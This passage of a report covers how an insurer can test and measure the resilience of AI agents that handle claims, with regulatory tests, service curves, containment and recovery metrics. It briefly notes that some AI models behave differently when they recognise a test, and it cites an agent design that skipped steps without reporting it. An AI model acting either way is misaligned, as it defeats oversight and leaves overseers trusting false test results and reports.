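If a breach occurs in the fortieth run, the insurer has to restart the count once engineers have repaired the fault, rather than finishing the remaining 20, because the earlier runs tested the old version of the software. The same applies, at least in part, when the supplier changes the model. Even 3,000 clean runs cover only disruptions like those the testers chose.

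Ten copies of the system can complete 300 three-hour runs of the automated part in 90 hours. But 25 handlers and a duty manager can't go through the test 300 times, and one passed drill gives almost no information about how often people will fail. The full drill is therefore better for finding faults than for estimating that rate.

### What EU law makes trading firms test

EU rules already require trading firms to test continuity and containment together. Under the European Commission's Regulation 2017/589, a firm must test an algorithm before deployment to ensure that it keeps working in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off when necessary. After deployment, the firm must assess and validate its systems every year, write a report, and correct any deficiencies. The assessment covers algorithms bought from other companies as well as those the firm built.

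The yearly stress test covers the trading systems and the controls around them, including the kill function, real-time monitoring and business continuity arrangements. All must withstand increased order flows or market stress. The firm tests with twice the largest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months. It also tests with twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests must not disturb the live system. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, has a self-assessment form that covers these duties article by article.

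The doubling rule is clear and easy to check, but the result depends on how eventful the last six months were. If the insurer's busiest day in that period had brought 2,400 claims, the rule would require a test with 4,800, fewer than the storm's 6,000. A firm can test beyond the minimum, and its yearly assessment is a sensible time to consider whether doubling is enough.

Firms also mostly run these tests on themselves. DORA requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo something closer to an outside attack, which regulators call threat-led penetration testing. At least once every three years, skilled testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the rest of the staff react as they would to a real intrusion. The test can include the firm's technology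 suppliers.

A test of this kind starts with an attacker, so it could show that an intruder can raise the agents' payment limit, but it wouldn't normally show what happens when a storm triples the number of claims or a government withdraws the model.

### The Bank of England's exercises

Britain also tests many financial firms at once. In November 2018, 29 firms and market infrastructures practised responding to a severe cyber attack that put a major bank out of action, according to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019). QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise* describes SIMEX 22, a two-day exercise for 50 regulated firms. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a later scenario in which an infrastructure failure required a total shutdown.

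The newest test, which the Bank of England launched in April 2026, comes closest to the insurer's problem. It covers disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* says the test will run throughout the year. The Bank invites systemically important firms in rotation, and they may decline.

Collective tests can reveal problems that no firm could find alone, for example that 50 firms have all named the same second supplier.

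### Parliament asks for AI stress tests

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee wanted such tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026).

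Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries to simulate whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together and deepen a crisis. Breeden also mentioned two severe but plausible scenarios, published by an industry taskforce, in which attackers use AI.

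The committee published her letter on 16 April with replies from the Treasury and the FCA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, partly welcomed the Bank's work. She criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct financial oversight by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. A minister said the first decisions about which companies to include should come that year.

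Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering such a test. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It was also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities would coordinate their response to several simultaneous cyber incidents.

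Ten months after the committee's report, the stress test was still a plan for the following year. Its announced focus is sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. An insurer would still have to design its own test of whether its agents misprice wet wiring and whether its managers can stop them.

### How tests mislead

A test on an announced date measures how the insurer copes when its staff are prepared. If everyone knows that the test starts at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, all 25 handlers will be at their desks with working passwords, but at 3 a.m. on a Sunday there may be only two. In a storm, 25 emergencies arrive every hour, so 125 would be waiting by 8 a.m. The insurer can announce only the month and tell a few people the day and hour. One of them needs the authority to end the test at once if a real emergency begins.

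Testing a plan with rested staff makes it look better than it is. A three-hour test cannot show how handlers decide claims on the fifth day of a storm, after sleeping badly in their own damaged homes. If their pace falls from ten cases a day to seven, 25 handlers clear 175, fewer than the day's 180 emergency referrals. A drill at the end of a busy week would give a more realistic figure, although it wouldn't reproduce five days of strain.

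A test in which a colleague plays the supplier can hide delays, because the colleague usually answers the phone. San Francisco's dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline during the blackout, but an exercise with a stand-in would have recorded no delay. A simulated second model has the same defect, because it always has spare capacity. If a supplier refuses to join the test, the insurer can use delays from past incidents instead of the supplier's promises.

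Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test claims should look as much as possible like real ones.

When a test is repeated, staff learn the scenario and engineers adjust the triggers to it, so the results improve even if the service would do no better in a different storm. The insurer can hold some scenarios back from staff and engineers, and have someone outside the claims department write them.

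### Few results reach the public

Organisations publish very little about how their services perform in such tests. The trading rules require firms to produce a validation report every year but do not require them to publish it. The Bank released only high-level findings from the 2018 exercise, and it plans to publish only thematic findings from its current stress test, in summer 2027, more than a year after the launch. Customers and competitors cannot learn from such findings which firms failed, or how often.

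Publishing a full account of a failed stop would show attackers where the controls are weak, and firms might choose easier tests if every failure became public. But an insurer could disclose the general scenario, the number of independent runs, the pass marks it set beforehand, how many of those marks it missed, and whether its suppliers took part, without giving a full account.

The researchers who inject faults into agents are much more open. Iannillo and colleagues released their code and data, as did Zhou and colleagues. Their agents worked on benchmark tasks, however, so an insurer can use their methods but has to measure its own failure rates.

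## Measure how well the service held up

After a drill, the insurer can compare the results with the pass marks it set beforehand. After a real disruption, it also has to work out how much service its customers lost, whether the agents stayed within their powers, and how well people took over.

### The service curve

A service curve plots the share of normal service that an organisation delivers at each moment before, during and after a disruption. Engineers often call it a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", because the vertical axis usually shows performance. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), who studied communities' resilience to earthquakes, measured the loss as the area between full service and the curve:

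R = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t. The disruption begins at t₀, and service is back to normal at t₁. The shortfall at time t is 100 − Q(t), and the integral adds up the shortfalls to give the total loss, R. If the insurer has one figure for each day, it can add the daily shortfalls instead. A day without any service adds 100 percentage-point-days to R.

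The result depends on what Q counts. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications and found "underexplored nuance" in how researchers define performance. If the insurer answers 3,000 of the 6,000 claims that arrive on a storm day, Q is 150% when measured against an ordinary day's output of 2,000, but 50% when measured against the claims received that day. The insurer defines Q as the share of claims sent on a given day that it answers within 48 hours, which is closer to what customers experience.

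### Two disruptions with the same loss

Suppose the insurer has two disruptions in ordinary weather, when customers send 2,000 claims a day. In the first, a supplier cuts the agents' capacity and restores it gradually. In the second, the app loses every claim sent on one day and four-fifths of those sent the next. Engineers find the missing claims a week later.

| | Capacity cut | Lost claims |
|---|---|---|
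| Service on days 1 to 6 | 100, 40, 40, 60, 80, 100% | 100, 0, 20, 100, 100, 100% |
| Total loss | 180 percentage-point-days | 180 percentage-point-days |
| Depth | 60 points | 100 points |
| Duration | 4 days | 2 days |
| Speed of recovery | 20 points a day | 50 points a day |

Each disruption caused a loss equal to 1.8 days of full service. The table's other rows follow the usual engineering measures, which *Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts into magnitude, duration, area and rate. Service fell further after the lost claims but recovered faster.

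The insurer's tolerance is that it answers every emergency within 48 hours, and 200 of the 2,000 daily claims are emergencies. During the capacity cut, the insurer answers at least 800 claims a day in time, so it can answer every emergency by taking those first. When the app loses claims, the insurer can't take the emergencies first because it has never seen them. The app loses 200 emergencies on the second day and 160 on the third, and the insurer misses the deadline for all 360 households. The insurer can therefore stay within its tolerance during the capacity cut, but not when the app loses claims.

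If the insurer had counted only claims that reached its queue, the second curve would have stayed at 100% throughout.

A single curve also records only one event. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that curves from several different disruptions reveal more about a system's general ability to cope, although combining them creates other problems.

### Wrong answers and missing customers

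The insurer can adjust the curve for errors by multiplying each day's service by the share of answers that are correct. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong during the capacity cut. Service on the four disrupted days falls from 40, 40, 60 and 80% to 36, 36, 54 and 72%, and the loss rises from 180 to 202. The disruption also breaches the insurer's 2% limit on wrong payments, so it now falls outside the tolerance.

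This adjustment makes silent degradation visible. If the agents answer every claim on time for five days but get a tenth of them wrong, the plain curve shows no loss, while the adjusted curve shows the loss of half a day of service.

The adjusted figure is less certain, because the insurer estimates the error rate from a sample. Seven errors in 70 checks are consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 20%, which puts the loss from the capacity cut between 189 and 224. Surveyors' reports will narrow the range weeks later, so the insurer should expect to redraw the curve.

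Multiplying also counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. But a customer whom the insurer overpaid by 15% is better off than one who got no answer, and a family that believes a mistaken refusal and stops asking for help is worse off.

The average can hide a group that gets no service. Suppose 10% of customers can claim only by phone, and the phone line fails for 18 days. Overall service never drops below 90%, and the loss is again 180. But those customers cannot claim at all during the failure, and if a tenth of their claims are emergencies, 360 emergency claims go unanswered. The insurer can find such cases by plotting separate curves for emergencies, for each way of making a claim, and for each region.

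| Disruption | Loss adjusted for errors | Emergencies that miss 48 hours | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cut, emergencies first | 180 | 0 | Yes |
| The same, with a tenth of answers wrong | 202 | 0 | No |
| Capacity cut, claims taken in random order | 180 | 360 | No |
| Lost claims | 180 | 360 | No |
| Phone line down for 18 days | 180 | 360 | No |

### Harm to people who are not customers

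A provider's own curve leaves out people who never used the service. During the San Francisco blackout, a curve of Waymo's completed rides would have reflected stranded passengers but not the patient whose ambulance was delayed 40 minutes by a stalled car. Suspending the service earlier would have been the right decision because it would probably have reduced the harm to everyone else on the road, but the curve would have shown only a greater loss of rides.

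Harm to outsiders needs a separate measure in its own units. One Waymo car blocked public transport for 41 minutes. If the vehicle behind it had 50 people aboard, they lost about 34 hours in total. The city held these records, and Waymo could not have calculated the figure from its own data. The city also needed a baseline, and SFMTA used the previous Saturday.

The outsiders in the insurer's case include neighbours who share a wall with an unrepaired house and roofers waiting for payment. The insurer's claims database doesn't include either group's losses, so after a storm the insurer could ask local councils and trade associations for their figures.

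### Measuring containment

A curve that counts only answers would show full service even if the agents sent every customer's money to the wrong person on time, so containment needs separate measures. Suppose that on the morning of a storm, a fault makes the agents send some payments to bank accounts that are not on the policy, which their limits forbid. The first of these payments goes out at 9:00, a customer reports a missing payment at 9:40, and a hold takes effect at 9:50. Staff initially learn of 12 such payments and recover them all. A full search of the bank's record finds 40 in total, and staff recover none of the other 28.

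| Measure | Definition | Example | Data and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first action outside the limits to the first alert | 40 minutes | Payment record (bank), alert log (insurer) |
| Time to narrow or stop | From the first alert to the last such action | 10 minutes | Payment record (bank), control server's log (insurer) |
| Actions outside the limits | Their number and the money involved | 40 payments | Payment record (bank), permissions in force (insurer) |
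| Share reversed | Actions put right, divided by all that staff have found | 30% | Refunds (bank), complaints (insurer) |
| Time until trusted again | From the stop to the return of full powers | 3 days | Results of handlers' checks (insurer) |

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring rollback against every affected item found, including items derived from the original error. If an insurer's agents had copied a wrong account number into a policy record, later payments to that account would count too. An insurer that counted only the payments it first heard about could report that it had reversed 100% while missing the later ones. Some actions have no remedy. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises identifying these before enabling the system and putting stricter controls on them.

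*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds the share of unsafe actions that a control intercepts before they have an outside effect. If the bank had refused another 60 payments to unknown accounts, the share would be 60 out of 100. The paper also counts serious actions that monitoring missed and measures the burden of false alarms. An insurer could improve its stopping times by holding payments at the slightest doubt, but the false alarms would then show up in the results.

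The average time to notice an incident is biased because it includes only incidents that someone noticed. An insurer with poor monitoring may report a short average because nobody has noticed its worst incidents yet. Regularly searching the records for incidents, even when no alarm has gone off, would reduce this bias.

Pan and colleagues want a single log that links each task to the system's configuration, the information and tools it used, its permissions, any human intervention, and the outside effects. The insurer can record most of this itself, but it relies on the company that hosts the model to know when the model changed. The insurer's contract should require that company to provide the date of each change, because without it the insurer may not be able to tell when a fault began.

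### Measuring how people take over

Suppose the agents stop at 9:00 and a handler decides the first claim by hand at 9:35. The takeover time is 35 minutes, even if the handler spent 30 of them looking for a password. If 20 of the 25 handlers can sign in, and each can decide eight claims a day, the fallback delivers 160 claims a day, or 64% of the planned 250. The insurer can calculate all this from login records and queue timestamps, and it holds both unless an outside company runs its login system.

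Fast decisions can be wrong, so the insurer also measures the share of manual decisions that are mistaken, by having a second handler review them and by checking them against surveyors' later reports.

An average wait can hide missed deadlines. Suppose 170 of a day's 180 emergency referrals get an answer within an hour, and the other ten wait 60 hours. The average wait is at most 4.3 hours, even though ten households waited longer than a 48-hour limit. The insurer should report the longest waits and the number of breaches. It should also measure how many cases the agents decided alone but should have referred. These cases never enter the queue, so only the random checks can find them.

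Outsiders often lack the data for these measures. For example, Waymo's figures for the blackout show how its cars' stoppages ended but not how long the cars waited for a remote assistant.

### Reliability scores for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures for the agents themselves, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little.

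Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time can score differently. One that always handles nine kinds of claim correctly and always fails on the tenth scores 1, while one that fails at random on a tenth of every kind scores 0.64. The insurer can manage the first agent much more easily, because it can send the tenth kind of claim to handlers. But an agent that gets every claim wrong also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

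Anyone using the formula should check which version they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a catalogue of agent measures, prints a different one, apparently from an earlier draft with a mistake that Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected. With five runs per task, that version gives a task about −0.25 whether the agent completes it three times or four. The corrected formula gives 0.04 for three completions and 0.36 for four.

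The robustness measure divides accuracy under disturbed conditions by normal accuracy. Most models scored close to the maximum when Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, whereas Iannillo and colleagues saw agents' task scores fall by more than half. The kinds of fault may explain the difference. Nearly all of Iannillo and colleagues' faults were permanent, while Rabanser and colleagues' faults occurred with a probability of 20%, so a second attempt could often succeed.

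Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because the average could hide a rare catastrophe. But their safety score still combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the violations are, so an agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four minor violations.

These scores can help predict the service's performance only when combined with other figures. Suppose the agents score 0.9 for robustness to unfamiliar wording in customers' claims, so the share of claims they settle correctly falls from 90% to 81%. If they recognise every claim they can't settle, referrals on an ordinary day rise from 200 to 380, but the handlers can clear only 250. If they recognise none of the additional failures, referrals stay at 200 and the insurer sends out 180 more wrong answers. Predictability measures help show which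 outcome is more likely, because they test whether an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. On the general assistant tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in this ability, and some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

None of the 12 measures includes the number of claims, handlers or suppliers. A perfectly consistent agent that refers 30% of a storm's claims would still leave the insurer with 1,550 more referrals each day than its handlers can clear. An erratic agent might do little damage if it can only sort claims. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the components' scores to get a score for the service unless evidence shows that the components fail independently. The agents and their fallback could fail together if they share a login system or a power supply.

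### Scores for recovery from errors

Measures of how agents recover are less developed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, says researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works. It proposes injecting corrupted data and partial failures, then scoring how often the system recovers, how much it loses and what resources recovery takes.

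*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) measured recovery time in 200 partly simulated runs of a system of agents. The median was 6.21 seconds, and faults came an average of 6.73 seconds apart. The paper's formula for uptime, 6.73 ÷ (6.73 + 6.21), gives 52%, which leaves 48% for recovery. The paper instead concludes that the system spent about 8% of its running time on recovery, but that figure is the value of a separate index that sets a lower bound on uptime.

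Simulated human approval took a median of 12.22 seconds in these runs, while the insurer's handlers need 48 minutes for a claim. Or's paper also defines recovery time as starting when the system detects a fault, although it lists detection delay as a component. By that definition, a pricing error that nobody noticed for three weeks could have a recovery time of a few seconds.

Some failures have no recovery time because the system never recovers from them. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design with pre-programmed alternatives that recovered from an anticipated tool failure in about 10 milliseconds. When several unanticipated failures coincided, it finished the task but skipped steps without reporting it. Averaging only the successful recoveries would make this design look excellent because the average would leave out the second case.

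Evidence from real use is less encouraging, though strongly biased. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected public reports of recovery attempts in 38 systems for running agents, most of them for writing software. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Resuming from a saved point fully succeeded in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's work in one of 15. Using logs fully succeeded in seven of 25 reports, with no outright failures, because logs let people find and repair the damage.

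These are not failure rates, because people seldom file an issue when a recovery works, and for 98 of the 128, the operator's only evidence was issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers report problems. AI models assigned the initial labels, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label without a second human coder.

None of the 38 systems in the study offered a way to compensate for an agent's completed actions in outside systems. Restoring an agent to its state at 9:00 would not bring back money it sent at 9:10, so the insurer cannot use a supplier's claim that its agents can "roll back" to estimate the share of payments it could reverse.

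### Whether to use a single score

Combining all these measures into one resilience score would shorten reports, but the score would depend on choices the reader cannot see. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) shows this with the Oroville dam, the tallest in the United States, which nearly collapsed in 2017. The study drew several service curves for the same events, and the measured resilience changed with the timescale and with whether the dam's function was defined as storing water or releasing it. Its other objection is that the curves leave out the improvised actions that saved the dam. An insurer that kept only its service curve would lose the same kind of information, so it should also record what its staff did and why.

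The argument for using a single value is that decisions require comparisons. Poulin and Kane (2021) explain in *The Effect of Time-Varying Value on Infrastructure Resilience Assessments* that analysts reduce curves to a single value to make systems, scenarios and policies easier to compare. Separate measures can rank two options only when one is at least as good as the other on every measure. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each measure matters, and without a formula that judgement isn't written down.

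Suppose the insurer can prevent only one of two problems, the capacity cut that makes a tenth of answers wrong or the lost claims. The capacity cut produces 440 wrong answers and no late emergencies, while the lost claims produce 360 late emergencies and no wrong answers. A similar number of ordinary claims wait in each case. The insurer should prevent the lost claims if a late emergency is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrong answer, and the capacity cut otherwise.

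The board can state the weight it uses and check whether another reasonable weight would change the decision. Few people would consider a family's third night under an open roof only 1.2 times as bad as an average pricing error, so here the insurer can choose to fix the app without agreeing on an exact weight.

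## Judge whether resilience is improving over the years

The insurer's board has paid for reserve staff, fixed rules and drills, and after a few years it will want to know whether the claims service has become harder to disrupt. The record of real disruptions is usually too short to show whether it has.

### Too few shocks to compare

If the insurer breached its tolerance four times in one five-year period and once in the next, the drop could be luck. If nothing had improved, each of the five breaches would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the later period would have had at most one of them 19% of the time. Even five breaches followed by none would happen by luck about 3% of the time.

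Different shocks also strain different parts of the service. A storm strains the handlers, while a government order that withdraws a model strains the arrangements with the second supplier, so success in one is weak evidence about the other. The service also changes between shocks. If a five-day storm comes once every five years, the insurer will probably have replaced its models several times and lost many of its handlers before the next one.

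### Why average recovery time misleads

Many software companies judge their progress by their average time to recover from an incident (MTTR). Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, traces the measure to factories, where the same parts break repeatedly and repairs take a predictable time. Most software incidents are short, but a few are very long. At the network company Cloudflare, for example, most are brief, but one on 18 November 2025 lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes, according to Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025).

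A few long incidents can move the average in the wrong direction. The table shows four possible years for the insurer, all starting from the same ordinary performance.

| Year | Outages | Average | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine of 20 minutes, one of 10 hours | 78 minutes | Starting point |
| B | Nine of 10 minutes, one of 12 hours | 81 minutes | Engineers halved the short outages |
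| C | One of 10 hours | 600 minutes | Engineers prevented all the short outages |
| D | Nine of 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Nothing improved, but no long outage occurred |

The insurer's average was best in the year it was merely lucky and worst in the year its engineers prevented nine outages.

*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič published by Google, tested whether average incident duration could reveal a known improvement. Davidovič took incident durations from three companies, drew two random groups from each company's data, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. He then compared the groups' averages and repeated the process many times. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the sizes of Davidovič's datasets, and Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results.

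| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the improved group had the longer average | Runs in which its average was at least 15 minutes shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At the two companies with fewer incidents, a manager who bought a product that shortened every incident would still have had about a two-in-five chance of seeing the average duration rise. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the average rose in about a third of runs.

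Nash wants companies to stop using the measure. A later simulation by jabenninghoff, in *Measuring Incident Duration*, supports the narrower conclusion that durations can reveal a large change at a company with many incidents. It used a statistical test suited to such lopsided data. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after it, the test detected a 50% improvement 97% of the time, but a 10% improvement only about 8% of the time. Detecting a 10% improvement reliably took about 4,000 incidents in each group. If the insurer has 20 outages a year, it would need 400 years of records to confirm a 10% improvement and ten years to confirm that it had halved its recovery times, provided nothing else changed.

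The average also understates what customers go through, because a long outage affects more of them. In year A, the longest outage accounts for 600 of the 780 minutes. If claims arrive steadily, 77% of affected customers encounter that outage, and affected customers face an outage of 466 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for the average outage. Brooker (2026) points out that the gap between these two averages depends on the variance of the durations divided by their average, which here is 30,276 ÷ 78, or 388 minutes.

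How long an incident lasts isn't a good guide to its harm either. Nash found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity in the same 7,000 or so incidents. For example, one company spent 116 hours on a log update that it wasn't very concerned about.

Some companies track other figures alongside the average. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the average. It also sets targets of dealing with more than 80% of the most serious incidents within 30 minutes and bringing the number that last over an hour towards zero. Counting breaches of a limit is closer to how the insurer's tolerance works, but the insurer would still have few events to count, so most of its evidence has to come from elsewhere.

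### Repeat one test and vary another

The insurer can generate far more data by replaying old claims, which can reveal an improvement that decades of real storms might not. Suppose it keeps 500 storm claims with known correct payments and runs them through each new version of the agents. The old version gets 25 wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, including five that both get wrong. So 20 claims go wrong only with the old version and five only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the new one would occur about once in 500 times.

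The agents made ten errors in the 500 replayed claims, which is exactly the 2% limit on wrong payments. The true rate on such claims could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 4%, so the replay doesn't show that the agents are within the limit. The replay also leaves out the handlers and managers, and testing them takes a drill.

A fixed scenario makes the drills comparable from year to year, but staff learn it. Suppose they repeat the same storm drill for three years and take 25 minutes to stop the agents in the first year, 12 in the second and 6 in the third. In new scenarios over the same years, they take 24, 26 and 23 minutes. They have improved only at the familiar drill, and the insurer would have missed this if it had run no others. New scenarios vary in difficulty, so a change of a few minutes between them means little. The insurer can take ideas for new scenarios from disruptions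 at other firms. The FCA cites the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as plausible scenarios that firms should consider.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have disrupted the service but didn't, because someone noticed it or a later safeguard worked. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and staff can study them without the blame and pressure that follow an outage.

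Nash describes how, in 2019, a database engineer at GitLab noticed that a server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The cause was an expired certificate, and the team found that it had lost the key it needed to issue a new one. The live service was still working only because its existing connections had stayed open, and an interruption could have made servers across the system refuse new connections. Every repair the team considered required restarting all the services at once, which was risky. GitLab's outage statistics for that week would not have shown this danger.

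For the insurer, a duplicate payment that the bank rejects is a near miss, because the agents' own software should have prevented it. Nash concedes that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as difficult as defining recovery time. The number of near misses is also hard to interpret alone, since a rise from 10 to 30 could mean that the agents are making more mistakes or that handlers have become more willing to report them. The bank's rejections are a steadier measure because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, so the insurer should count them separately.

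### Six indicators and how to game them

de Vesine and Luck, of the software company Datadog, warn that simple measures of rare events produce false insights and perverse incentives. The same danger applies to the measures that replace them, particularly if bonuses depend on the result.

| Indicator | How someone could game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a fixed scenario | Tune the agents and rehearse the staff for that storm | Report the results on new scenarios beside them |
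| Near misses | Stop reporting them, or report trivial ones | Count the bank's refusals separately |
| Share of test findings closed | Record only easy findings, or close one by rewriting a document | Require a retest, signed off outside the claims department |
| Age of the last live switch-off | Switch off one small region for ten minutes at 3 a.m. | Record the length, the hour and the share of claims affected |
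| Staff practice hours | Count training videos, or let a few volunteers do most of the hours | Report the claims settled unaided by the least practised people |
| Changes since the last full test | Call every change minor | Produce the list automatically from the software's change log |

A percentage or a total can look good while the most serious problem remains unfixed. If the insurer has closed 18 of 20 findings, it can report 90% closed, even if the two still open are serious: handlers cannot sign in when the main login system fails, and nobody answers the bank's phone line at night. The insurer should report its most serious open finding and how long it has been open.

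If 36 reserves each practise four days a year, they total 144 days. The total is the same if 12 of them practise 12 days each and the other 24 don't practise at all, but meeting the 48-hour limit by hand would need all 36.

### A yearly test of a model that has gone

A test result can quickly go out of date when Anthropic retires the model that was tested. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and requests to a retired model fail. In the three cases below, customers got 60 or 61 days' notice.

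| Model | Notice | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

Suppose the insurer ran its yearly test on 1 September 2026 with agents that used Sonnet 4.5. The notice came 29 days later, and the model became unavailable on 30 November. For the nine months until the next test in September 2027, the board's latest test report would describe agents that no longer existed.

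The schedule gives some earlier warning by listing a date before which each model will not retire. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic listed 5 August for Opus 4.1, and the model retired that day, a year after its release. Sonnet 4.5 lasted two months beyond its date. The insurer should therefore plan for each model to retire on its listed date.

Other platforms can retire the same model on a different date. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platforms on 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed 23 August. Anthropic emails customers who use its API directly, so if the insurer's pricing tool contains a model, the notice may reach only the tool's vendor.

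Moving to a newer model can also break software that worked before. Anthropic's recent models reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. If the insurer's engineers had adjusted the temperature for Sonnet 4.5, the same requests to the replacement would return errors until they removed the setting. They would find this problem in a quick trial, but not by only writing a plan to "switch to the recommended model".

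### When to test again

The calendar alone is a poor guide, so the insurer also ties its tests to changes.

| Change | Before it goes live | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Canary set, 500-claim replay and 60 automated containment runs | Stop and restart drill with staff |
| New supplier | The same, plus a switch to the supplier and back at storm volume | Drill using the supplier's real emergency contacts |
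| Wider powers for the agents | Awkward claims on both sides of the new limit, with new triggers and a new bank cap | Extra checks on decisions the agents could not make before |
| Fewer or different staff | New calculation of storm capacity, and a login test for each new person | Takeover drill led by someone new to the role |

Ten copies of the system can finish the 60 three-hour containment runs in 18 hours. The insurer can finish all this in sixty days if it starts when the notice arrives. If it waits until the last week, it will have to use an untested model or go without one.

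Small staffing changes deserve more attention than they usually get, because a vacancy nobody would notice on a normal day can interrupt service after a storm. On a storm day, the 25 handlers have exactly enough time for 180 emergency referrals and 70 checks. If one leaves, the other 24 can do only 60 checks, and under the insurer's rules the agents must stop settling ordinary claims the next day.

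When a government order or an urgent security fix leaves no time to test a change beforehand, the insurer can run the canary set within the hour and let the agents pay only advances until the replay and containment runs are complete. Small changes also add up, so the insurer repeats the full drill after every five of them, or after twelve months if fewer occur. Five is arbitrary, but it stops a team from replacing the whole system through changes that are each too small to trigger a test.

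### What the new British reports will add

British financial firms will report incidents and suppliers under new rules from 18 March 2027. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) sets out its version, and the Bank of England's *PS7/26* (2026) contains the PRA's parallel rules that cover insurers. The regulators share one definition of an incident, which according to Mondaq covers events that disrupt a service to an outside user or compromise the availability, integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of that user's data.

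Once an insurer decides an incident is serious enough to report, it has 24 hours to send the first notice. It must send a final update within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 at the latest. The 24 hours start when the insurer makes its decision, so an insurer that takes a week to decide can still report on time. The insurer should record how long that decision takes.

Better reports could help with the shortage of data. The FCA says firms don't always report incidents consistently. In jabenninghoff's example, one organisation would need 80 years to collect enough incidents to detect a 10% improvement, but 80 organisations together could do it in one year. Regulators with comparable reports from many firms could find patterns that no insurer could see in its own history. They will have to allow for the new definition, which may itself raise the number of reported incidents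 after March 2027.

The reports will omit near misses. TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules* and Macfarlanes' *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* both add that a firm may still have to disclose a serious one under Principle 11, the FCA's general duty of openness with regulators. Leaving near misses out spares firms a lot of paperwork, but regulators will receive little of the most plentiful evidence between disasters, so the insurer has to keep its own record of them.

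It is also unclear how the definition applies to silent degradation. If the agents pay 2,100 customers on time but pay them too little, the service has not stopped, so the insurer would have to judge whether the errors count as a disruption or a loss of data integrity.

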